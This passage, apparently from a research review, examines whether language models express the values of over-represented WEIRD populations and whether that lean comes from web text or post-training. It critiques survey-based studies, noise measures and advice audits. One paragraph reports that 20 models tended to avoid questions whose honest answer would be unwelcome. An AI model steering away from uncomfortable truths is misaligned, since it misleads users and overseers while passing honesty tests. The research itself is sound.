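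The rival view is that people's values are what they endorse after thinking carefully and learning the relevant facts. This fits the smoker's case well, because he would tell you that he wants to stop. But careful thought may change what people say without changing what they do. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors about eating the meat of mammals. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated it morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not significantly different from the share among the other professors.

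The ethics professors reported their own dinners, and one meal is a small sample of a person's behavior. Still, the result should worry anyone who would rely on considered statements, because few people have thought about ethics for longer. It is hard to interpret the smoker's purchases without his statements, or to know how far to trust the ethicists' statements without knowing what they ate. Records that link the same person's words and conduct would therefore be far more useful than a larger collection of either alone, but a web corpus has few of them. Whether a machine should learn from statements or conduct is a separate question.

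### Language models that say one thing and choose another

Researchers have recently looked for the same gap in language models, where it is easy to ask the same system both kinds of question. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values, such as loyalty or social power, in 132 scenarios that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. Separately, they had the models choose between two written actions, one in line with the value and one against it. A language model had generated the actions, and 27 people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90.

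The size of the gaps, which the paper describes as substantial, depends heavily on the measure. The models' statements and choices disagreed in only 14 to 19 per cent of cases. The alarming figures are F1 scores, which here measure how well statements and choices match on the values that a model rejects. Since models agree with 70 to 80 per cent of the values, the score rests on a minority of the answers. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18 overall and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56, although their statements and choices disagreed at similar rates, in 19 and 15 per cent of cases.

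Some of the contradictions are also debatable. One model rejected social power in Indian workplaces but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. The researchers count this as endorsing dominance, but it sounds like a manager's ordinary job.

Several models were less consistent in African and Asian scenarios than in North American and European ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. Having little training text about the Philippines could explain this, but so could poorly written descriptions of actions in the Philippines, since a model wrote those too.

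*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) showed that the match between models' stated values and their choices depends heavily on which answers are allowed. It compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in abstract questions with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models always had to pick a side, the two rankings often matched poorly. Allowing "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract questions improved the match markedly, because it removed weak preferences. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, many models declined to choose so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Showing a model its own ranking before the dilemmas did not reliably make its choices more consistent, and it made the Claude models' choices less consistent.

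In all these tests the "actions" are still answers to a question. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize an earlier study for treating choices in hypothetical cases as revealed preferences. They had 20 models choose between tasks and required each model to carry out the task it chose. All 20 tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. The researchers estimate that models would choose such a question only about 14 per cent of the time over an otherwise similar one without this feature. A model could pass every test of honesty in its answers and still show this pattern, because the pattern concerns which questions it chooses to answer. But the researchers did not ask the models to state their values, so the result doesn't measure a gap between stated values and actions.

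*Value Leakage* (2026) compares how much AI models said they liked a donation to various recipients with a measure closer to conduct, the number of times each model tried to send that recipient 0.01 bitcoin. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures look similar to the human ones, but they come from comparing recipients within one model, whereas most of the human studies compare people with one another.

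A model's statements are also only one way to find out what it has learned. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated what models represent internally while they move through simple grid worlds. The models often represented useful information more reliably than they acted on it. "Value" in that paper means how good a move is for reaching a goal, so the finding isn't directly about morals, but it shows that a model can fail to act on information it has.

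Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, used software to classify whether a passage agrees or conflicts with a statement from the World Values Survey, even if the passage never states the value outright. They ran it on text written by a language model. Running it on web pages could help show the values a corpus implies as well as those it states, but the software is crude. For example, it classified "God is moderately important to me" as conflicting both with God being very important and with God being irrelevant.

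None of these studies varied the training text, so they can't show whether models are inconsistent because the people who wrote the text were. The wording of the questions could produce the same pattern, and so could post-training that changes the values a model states more than the choices it makes. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on stories in which characters who praise honesty return money they find, and the other on the same stories except that the characters keep it. If the second model praised honesty but chose to keep the money more often than the first, the text would be the cause.

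## Do language models express the values of the over-represented populations?

If a model absorbs the values of the people who wrote most of its training text, its answers to questions about values should resemble theirs. Researchers usually check this against the World Values Survey or a similar poll, in four steps:

1. They put each question to the model with its answer scale, such as how justifiable divorce is from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and tell it to reply with a number only.
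2. They repeat the question, because a model's answers vary, and average the replies.
3. They calculate each country's average answer to the same question.
4. They compare the model's averages with each country's across all the questions and see which countries come closest.

In the last step, researchers can compare the model's answers with a country's by correlation or by distance, and the two measures can give different results. Suppose a country's averages on three questions are 2, 4 and 6, and a model's are 5, 7 and 9. The correlation is 1, but the model is three points more permissive on every question. Some researchers instead use the answers to place the model on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map and see which countries are nearby.

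### Early tests on GPT and Claude

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables. GPT's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were least similar to those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

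They then calculated how strongly GPT's answers correlated with each nation's averages. This similarity fell as cultural distance from the United States rose, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations. The two measures are not fully independent, because both use World Values Survey answers. If GPT resembles Americans for any reason, its similarity to other nations will tend to fall with their distance from Americans. Indicators from outside the survey are better evidence. Similarity to GPT had a correlation of 0.85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index and 0.69 with the share of people who use the internet. But the rich, connected and Western nations are largely the same ones, so we can't tell from these correlations which of those features matters.

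Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a word-pairing task, which doesn't involve opinions. Asked to pair two of the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to choose hair and beard, which belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

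Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) gave one of Anthropic's models questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. When the questions were in English and named no country, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg et al., 2024) placed five GPT models on a cultural map with 107 countries and territories, and the models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

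These models are now several generations old, and each study tested a single company's products. More recent work covers more developers and languages.

### Asking in another language or naming a culture

People might get answers closer to their own values by writing in their own language or telling the model where they come from. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested both approaches on ten models from American, European and Chinese developers, mostly 2024 versions such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Hofstede Values Survey Module, a questionnaire that business researchers use to compare national cultures. They matched each of 11 languages with one country and collected 332,640 answers.

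The researchers had to discard most of the results from prompts that didn't tell the model to answer as a person, because the models kept switching between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4, for example, rated leisure time either very important or not at all important, and in the second case explained that an AI doesn't need any. According to the researchers, most previous studies had asked questions without this instruction, so some of the values those studies reported may be a model's description of itself.

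The main comparison used three kinds of prompt. The first was in a country's local language and told the model to answer as a human. The second was in the same language but told the model to answer as someone from that country. The third was in English and gave the same instruction as the second. The table shows how well the answers to the first and third kinds correlated with real people's answers to 23 World Values Survey questions.

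| Country | Local language: match with that country | Local language: match with Germany | English, culture named: match with that country | English, culture named: match with Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Brazil | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

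Asking questions in a different language did little to bring the models' answers closer to those of its speakers. When asked in Chinese, the models gave answers that matched Germans' far better than Chinese people's. Averaged over all 11 languages, the models' answers correlated at 0.75 with Germans', 0.73 with Americans', 0.71 with Dutch people's and 0.68 with Japanese people's, but only 0.10 with Indians'. The high correlation with Japanese answers suggests that "Western" is too narrow a label for the models' default, since Japanese respondents answer many of these questions much as Germans do.

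Naming the culture helped most for Egypt, the only country in the table where the models' answers ended up closer to local people's than to Germans'. They were even closer to Iranians' answers (0.67). Naming the culture didn't help for India.

The researchers also checked whether the models' answers to a given question varied between countries as people's answers do. On the World Values Survey questions, the average correlation was 0.23 when only the language changed, 0.38 when the prompt also named the culture, and 0.44 when an English prompt named the culture. On Hofstede's six dimensions, which include individualism, the correlations for the same three conditions were 0.10, 0.28 and 0.53. Each correlation rests on at most 11 countries, so any single one is unreliable, but the three conditions ranked in much the same order for most models.

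Surprisingly, English worked better than the culture's own language. Models may learn about other cultures mainly from what people write in English. If so, a model asked to answer as an Indian may rely heavily on outsiders' accounts, which leave out much of what Indians take for granted. Another possibility is that models follow instructions better in English. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

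Some replies were caricatures. When asked to answer as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. Llama 3.1 began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade".

The models also understated how much countries disagree about some moral issues. On abortion, the relative spread of national averages (their standard deviation divided by their mean) was 0.45 for people but 0.07 to 0.18 for the models, depending on the prompt. On homosexuality, it was 0.59 for people and 0.10 to 0.29 for the models, which mostly rated homosexuality as highly justifiable wherever the supposed respondent lived. The models did much better on the importance of religion when the prompt named a culture. Their spread was then 0.36 to 0.41, compared with 0.37 for people, and their answers tracked national differences closely. Naming a culture can therefore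 change a model's answers a lot on a well-known difference between countries and hardly at all on others.

Earlier results on naming a culture in the prompt were also mixed. Durmus and colleagues found that it could bring a model's answers closer to those of people in the named country, but warned that the model might be relying on stereotypes. Tao and colleagues found that, with the later GPT models, it improved the match for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories but not for the other 19 to 29 per cent.

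Another limitation of language is that many countries share one. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 kinds of behaviour are, using the languages of the survey interviews in each country. All the interviews in Argentina, Mexico and Guatemala were in Spanish, so the model's answers for these three countries are identical, even if their people's views differ.

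The model's answers changed with the language, but the changes didn't clearly follow language families. Its answers matched local people's best in English-speaking and western European countries. The model also understated the differences between WEIRD and other countries, while differences within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. These results come from a single small model from 2024, but they fit the larger study's finding that changing the language changes the answers without reliably bringing them closer to local people's.

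Naming the culture is the better approach, but users may not think to do it. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to move her mother into a care home, for example, may not mention her nationality. If she does, the model's answer may reflect the average views in her country, which she may not share.

### How much of a model's position is noise?

A model's position on the cultural map might change if the researcher phrased the instructions differently. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the size of this effect. They asked 12 models the ten questions behind the map and compared the results with 88 countries. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and included four from China as well as AceGPT, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text.

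The instructions came in 30 versions, which combined ten slightly different descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person" or "a world citizen", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. One version was also run ten times to see how much the answers varied when nothing changed.

Ten of the models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including the four Chinese ones, were in its self-expressive half. Of the other two, Llama 3.1-8B refused to rate abortion or homosexuality in any of the 30 versions, and AceGPT refused to answer the question about national pride. Such refusals limit the method because the questions that models refuse are often ones on which countries differ most.

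Tone had a large effect on some models. Changing it moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B, one of the Chinese models, by no more than 0.11.

Nguyen and Ahmad summarize these problems with a noise-to-signal ratio, which they calculate for each model *m* and question *q*:

NSR(*m*, *q*) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

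Each σ is a standard deviation. σ_seed measures how much the model's answers vary when researchers repeat the same prompt, and σ_prompt measures how much they vary across the 30 versions. σ_culture is the spread of the models' average answers to that question. When the ratio exceeds 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

Asked to rate how important God is in the respondent's life from 1 to 10, Google's small model Gemma2-2B gave answers that varied by 1.62 points when the prompt stayed the same and by 1.52 points across versions of the prompt. The models' averages had a spread of 1.90 points, so the ratio of noise to spread is (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90 = 1.65. Adding the two sources of noise overstates the total if they are independent. Combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares gives 2.22 and a ratio of 1.17, which is still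 above 1.

Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no ratio because of refusals. Among the other 117, the median ratio was 0.87, and 49 pairs had a ratio above 1. The highest was 5.56, for AceGPT on abortion. A large commercial model was not necessarily more stable. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini had one on two.

The ratio can't show that the models' Western lean is mostly noise, because its denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal, is the spread between models and doesn't include any country's answers. Suppose a dozen models all rate the justifiability of abortion at around 8, with a spread of 0.3, and one model's answers vary by 0.25 between repeats and 0.25 between versions. Its ratio is 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7, which fails the test. But if people in some country average 3, all the models differ from them by about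 five points, which is far more than noise of this size can explain.

A high ratio therefore shows that a question can't reliably distinguish between models. A stronger shared bias reduces the spread between models and so raises the ratio. The 49 failures are a good reason to distrust a claim that one model is more Swedish than another, but only a weak reason to doubt that the models lean the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad regard that shared lean as robust.

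A low ratio can also be misleading. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57 because the models' averages were so far apart. Yet its answer to the first version of the prompt differed from its answers to 25 of the 29 other versions.

Averaging repeated answers reduces some of this noise. If a model's answers vary by 1.62 points between repeats, the average of ten repeats has a standard error of about 0.5. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of tone, because that effect isn't random. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved the models towards the self-expressive and secular corner, so repeating a friendly prompt would only measure the shifted position more precisely.

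Small changes in a question's wording can also affect the results. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT sometimes refused to answer the survey's original wording. This rewording made the question the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. The median fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording. All their prompts were in English, so their results can't show whether the Chinese models or AceGPT would answer differently in Chinese or Arabic.

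### Answers that match no population

Some country will always be closest to a model's answers, even if none is close. Models may therefore have their own answer patterns, which happen to be nearer to Germany's than to Pakistan's. Atari and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they reduced their survey data to its main independent patterns of variation, GPT was near WEIRD countries on the two largest but an outlier on the third and fourth.

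The positions that Nguyen and Ahmad report also fit this reading. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from the same family, were about three units apart on the map, farther than tone shifted any model. Two small Qwen models scored so high on the secular axis that Nguyen and Ahmad had to mark them at the edge of their chart. The self-expressive half of the map also covers a great many positions, so a model that falls there is "Western" only in a loose sense.

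Part of the explanation may be that some of the questions behind the self-expression axis, such as those about happiness, trust and petitions, make little sense for a language model, but the prompt tells it to answer as a person. If its developers trained it to be cheerful and agreeable, it may say that it is happy and trusting, which would move it towards Sweden on the map regardless of what it had learned about Swedish values. Nguyen and Ahmad did not redraw the map without these questions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

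This objection applies less to the moral questions, where the results depend on the subject. In Vicario and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini almost always gave answers condemning fare-dodging, tax cheating, bribery and false benefit claims, and these answers were more severe than those of people in most countries. Its answers on political violence were generally more accepting than people's and varied more between countries. Neither pattern seems to match the values of an over-represented population.

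On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, by contrast, the model's answers stayed close to the range typical of WEIRD countries, whatever the language. The paper contradicts itself on whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than people elsewhere, so only the finding that its answers fell in a narrow range is reliable. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes a similar mixture in its ten models, which gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but took progressive positions on some, such as social tolerance.

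The two readings are compatible. On sex, religion and family, the models resemble the populations that write most of the web, as several independent studies have found. On cheating and political violence, at least one model doesn't closely resemble any population. Its severity about cheating could come from the text, because people who condemn fare-dodging in public may be more forgiving when an interviewer asks them privately. It could equally come from the later training that makes a model a polite assistant.

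### From survey answers to advice

A model's survey rating of divorce may not predict its advice to someone who asks whether to leave their husband, and few people ask chatbots for ratings. Mahajan and colleagues found that models' stated values can differ considerably from their choices in dilemmas. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) adds that a model may recognize a values questionnaire and give suitable answers that don't reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

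Jeripity Venkata asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas. In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while their ageing parents struggle at home. Others involve an arranged marriage, a degree chosen by the parents and a doctor who won't listen. The prompts were written for users in ten countries, in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

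The advice was reportedly 0.76 points more individualist on average than World Values Survey answers from the same countries. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey answers.

These gaps are not reliable, because the survey benchmark behind them appears to be faulty. The paper says it takes attitudes to divorce from question 45, but in the survey's seventh wave that question is about respect for authority, and divorce is question 185. Several countries also have a benchmark of exactly 1 or 5. Jeripity Venkata explains these as national averages at the end of the answer scale, but that would require nearly everyone in the country to have chosen the same extreme answer. The benchmarks look more like each country's position relative to the others. If so, subtracting them from an absolute score doesn't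 measure a gap, and the Japanese exception may be an artefact too.

The scores don't depend on the benchmark. Advice for users in India averaged about 3, the balanced midpoint, while advice for users in China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea averaged between 3.5 and 4.3. So the models adapted to some extent, but most of their advice was on the individualist side. An exception was that they tended to recommend caution when a user was sure that a manager had made a bad decision.

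Even these scores have two weaknesses. The scoring prompt told the judges which country the user came from, so their assumptions about that country may have influenced the scores. Several dilemmas also make the user's wishes plain. The newly married woman whose husband expects her to stay at home, for example, says she doesn't want to give up her career. A model that sided with whoever was asking would look individualist in her case but collectivist if her husband had written.

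The comparison between languages is cleaner because the judges saw the same country in both cases. When the prompt named the country, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. It had no statistically significant effect on GPT-5.4's advice. These shifts are small on a five-point scale and go in opposite directions, so prompting in the local language seems to be as unreliable for getting local advice as it is for getting local survey answers.

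Jeripity Venkata did not give the same three models a questionnaire, so the audit can't show whether survey answers predict advice. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving the same models both a questionnaire and the dilemmas, then checking whether those that rate divorce as more justifiable also recommend it more often. A better test would present each dilemma twice, once from each side of the family argument, to separate the model's values from its habit of agreeing with the user.

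## Does the skew come from the web text or from later training?

On sex, religion and family, released models give answers close to those of WEIRD populations. Tao and colleagues found this lean in GPT models and attributed it to the text the models learned from. But developers change a model a great deal between pretraining and release, so the lean could also come from post-training. The questionnaire itself could also produce it.

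These explanations make different predictions about base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. If the web text is responsible, a base model should already lean towards WEIRD populations, and one trained on text from other populations should lean elsewhere. If post-training is responsible, base models should show little lean. It should appear once developers add example answers or preference judgements, and its direction should depend on who wrote the answers and made the judgements. If the questionnaire is responsible, models with very different training should fall in the same part of the cultural map, and the lean should shrink when researchers measure values another way.

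More than one of these can be true. Pretraining might teach a model how both Swedes and Pakistanis talk about divorce, and post-training might then teach it to sound like a Swede unless someone asks otherwise. The evidence so far suggests that pretraining leaves lasting differences in what models favour and that post-training can shift those preferences considerably. Nobody has yet shown whether pretraining or post-training produces the WEIRD lean.

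### What reward models keep from pretraining

Developers often train a reward model to score answers, using people's judgements about pairs of answers. They then train the main model to give answers that score well. A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, so it might keep some values from its own pretraining.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the rest on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, half about the greatest thing (such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half about the worst. They then compared the scores of two sets of words that psychologists use. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern a person's own goals, and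 communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The difference was moderate. On average, the ten top-scoring words for a Llama-based model still included more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3), while those for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

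The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way. To see whether preference judgements could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 judgements, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 judgements to bring the two close together, and both still differed from models that started from Alibaba's Qwen.

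This is good evidence that preference training does not easily erase what a model brings from pretraining, but it isn't evidence about national cultures. Agency and communion resemble individualism and collectivism, but national culture doesn't obviously explain the differences between the models. Qwen, which is Chinese, favoured communion most, but Gemma also favoured it more than Llama did, and both of those come from American companies. Outsiders can't trace the differences to particular texts either, because the companies don't publish their pretraining data.

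Some of the other results may not reflect values. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst. A model that was just more likely to use such words would show the same pattern.

### Preferences that survive rewording

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied Olmo 3 7B, whose developers have released a copy of the model from each stage of training. They wrote 4,442 requests of the form "Choose a random popular butterfly" and made each one 30 times. They also put each choice into 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Their bias depth score is

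depth = share of direct answers that are the favourite × share of reworded answers that match it

After the first stage of post-training, Olmo chose the monarch butterfly every time when asked directly and 93 per cent of the time in the everyday situations, for a depth of 0.93. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73 per cent of answers to the direct request but only 13 per cent of answers to the reworded ones, for a depth of 0.09. Vo and colleagues count a model as biased on a request if its most common answer makes up more than 65 per cent of direct answers. They call the bias deep if the depth score is above 0.40 and shallow otherwise.

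The base model had deep biases on 9.8 per cent of requests and shallow ones, which a change of wording could undo, on 8.0 per cent. By the end of post-training, these figures had risen to 12.6 and 38.9 per cent. Post-training made the model repeat itself much more, but most of the increase was in shallow biases. Vo and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets most of the deep biases. However, some deep biases may have replaced others without changing the totals much. Even among the deepest biases after the first stage of post-training, the base model had the same favourite answer in only 62 per cent of cases.

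A favourite butterfly may reflect culture, since the monarch is best known in North America, but it is not a moral value. Researchers could use the same method to study values by checking whether a model's permissive answer on divorce stays the same across 30 changes of setting, and whether the base model gives it too. If so, neither the questionnaire's wording nor post-training would be a likely cause.

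### Where the spread of opinion disappears

The closest study to a direct test is *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), which uses questions from the World Values Survey to follow one model through post-training. It covers the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and three successive versions from Tulu 3, an openly documented post-training programme. Tulu 3's developers trained the model first on example answers, then on preference judgements, and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check.

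Ziaei gave each version a roughly 60-word description of a real survey respondent from one of 12 countries and asked how that person would answer one of six questions. One description was of a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia who respected authority, trusted other people and was moderately active in his community. The test had 10,000 pairings of a respondent with a question.

Accuracy alone would not show whether a model captures disagreement within a country, so Ziaei also measured dispersion retention:

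σ_r = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A dispersion retention of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. Suppose five people in a country answer 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a model predicts 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Both sets average 6, but the model's standard deviation is half as large, so its dispersion retention is 0.5. Ziaei calculated this for each question in each country and averaged the results.

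| Version | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After example answers | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference judgements | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The base model shows no gap between WEIRD and other countries. A large gap appears at the first stage of post-training, and later stages barely change it. Qwen 3.5 9B had a gap of at most 0.08 before any training on survey answers, but every other post-trained model in the study, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4, had a gap of at least 0.20.

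These models underestimate how much Nigerians differ from one another, and likewise Indonesians, more than they do for Germans or Australians. This is a different error from giving everyone the answers a German would give. As the example shows, a model can halve the spread of answers without changing the average, and the average size of the models' errors was broadly similar for both groups of countries. The gap in spread between the two groups therefore does not show that post-training moves a model's values towards those of WEIRD populations.

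The two faults can occur together. When Ziaei had GPT-4o predict respondents' answers on whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, it predicted "never" for everyone in every country, although Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). "Never" was the most common answer overall, so the model was usually right about individuals but missed a real difference between countries. When Ziaei instead asked GPT-4o for the distribution of answers and sampled from it, the spread returned, but accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. On this question at least, post-training may have changed GPT-4o's default answer more than the information it learned.

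The base model seemed to treat countries equally, but noise in its answers could be hiding a gap. Its answers varied more than people's, and it predicted 50.3 per cent of people's answers correctly, when always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6 per cent. Some of its variation must therefore be noise. However, the overall distribution of its answers was closer to people's than any other tested model's was, which pure noise would not explain. Ziaei also gave the base model plain text to continue and the later versions a chat, so the test format changed along with the training. All the prompts were in English, and the descriptions already stated much of each respondent's outlook.

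Even if the gap is real, post-training may only have exposed a weakness left by pretraining. A base model trained on little text about Nigeria might answer questions about Nigerians almost at random. Training on example answers would then teach it to give one confident reply, and the reply it learned best in pretraining might be a stereotype. Ziaei considers thin coverage in the pretraining text plausible but did not measure it.

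Noise is a problem for political tests as well. Random ratings from 1 to 10 average 5.5, so a model that answers at random looks neutral. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that post-training plays a decisive part in the worldview a model expresses, and cites David Rozado's finding that chat models lean left while base models are close to neutral. But Rozado warned that base models often answer such tests incoherently, so their neutral scores may reflect noise.

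### How post-training data can shift values

A controlled experiment avoids the problem of comparing a base model with a chat model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using 11 training sets, in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer rose from 0 to 100 per cent in ten-point steps.

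They measured the result with an agreement score:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A model that gave the Democratic answer to 120 questions, the Republican answer to 40 and some other answer to the rest would score 0.75. On questions the training had covered in different words, the models' answers were more imbalanced than their training data. If 70 per cent of the examples were Democratic, for instance, the score tended to be above 0.7. On questions the training had not covered, the models' answers shifted in the same direction but by less.

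Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the probabilities of all the answers. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because a model always gives its most likely answer, which would turn a 70 per cent preference into a certainty. The models followed the proportions in the data much more closely when they reasoned before answering.

So a modest imbalance in example answers could produce a larger one in a finished model. It is uncertain whether this happens with national cultures, because all the groups were American and the training used explicit opinion questions. Real post-training data contain far more requests for code, summaries and emails.

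A second result makes that objection less reassuring. Liu and colleagues had their trained models complete ordinary tasks, with no explicit opinion questions, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models, including some from other developers' model families, picked up the first models' political preferences. Many developers now generate part of their post-training data with existing models. A company in Beijing or Abu Dhabi that did this with an American model could import some of that model's values, even if the data contained no statements about religion or family.

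*Value Drifts* (2025) found that, during post-training, training on example answers set a model's values. Further training on widely used preference data hardly changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. Preference data could override the earlier values when the two answers were deliberately made to differ sharply in the values they expressed. This fits Ziaei's finding that the gap between countries opened when the model learned from example answers. The results also suggest that the people who write those answers, or the model that generates them, may have more influence than the people who later choose between two replies.

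However, post-training doesn't push every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of several models on conflicts between a cultural norm and a person's own preference. Post-training made Llama more likely to allow the preference, and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. Qwen and DeepSeek both come from Chinese developers, so the split doesn't follow nationality. If post-training alone caused the individualist lean in models' advice, the shift would probably be more consistent.

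### How much culture is in the data

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) looked for cultural content in datasets from different stages of training. They used a language model to label 5.6 million items, counting references to food, holidays and customs as well as preferences and social norms. The table shows the main results, with three further datasets for comparison.

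| Dataset | What it contains | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web pages for pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci | Instructions with example answers | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference judgements made by AI | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning problems | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instructions written by an international community | 68% |
| PRISM | Preference judgements from international participants | 50% |
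| ShareLM | Conversations that users shared | 24% |

Subject matter explains part of the drop. Mathematics makes up 42 per cent of the labelled Dolci prompts, and maths problems rarely involve things like festivals. But the share also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it fell from 88 per cent in the web pages to 49 per cent in the instructions and 36 per cent in the preference data.

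The comparison between pretraining and the later stages is rough. Sahu and colleagues sampled 100,000 English pages and 10,000 from each of the other languages, so English made up about 12 per cent of their web sample, far below its share of Common Crawl. The near-even sampling may also help explain why India, with its many written languages, came up most often. For the later stages, they labelled only the prompts, not the answers. A custom has many more chances to appear in a web page several hundred words long than in a one-line request.

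The labels are also not very reliable. Three human annotators agreed only modestly about what counted as cultural, with Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) between 0.24 and 0.57 depending on the language. The definition is so broad that 95 per cent of translation tasks qualified. For example, "Translate this story into Brazilian Portuguese" counts as cultural content, though it would teach a model nothing about Brazilian families.

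A large drop probably remains after allowing for all this, but its effect on values is uncertain. If post-training data contain little about culture, they may leave the values from pretraining mostly unchanged. Or long training on mathematics and code may erase some of what a model learned about less familiar societies, so that it defaults to the most common values. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much cultural knowledge post-training overwrites.

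Their own experiments cast some doubt on whether the amount of cultural content is what matters. When they further trained a small multilingual model on only the cultural part of an instruction dataset, its score on NormAd, a test of social norms, rose by just 0.2 percentage points, and its mathematics score fell by 5 points. In a separate experiment, they kept the whole dataset and added labels for culture, place and subject, which raised the NormAd score by 8 points over training on the same data without labels. This suggests that a model can learn more about norms from the same examples if they are labelled as belonging to a particular place.

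### Who writes the requests and judges the answers

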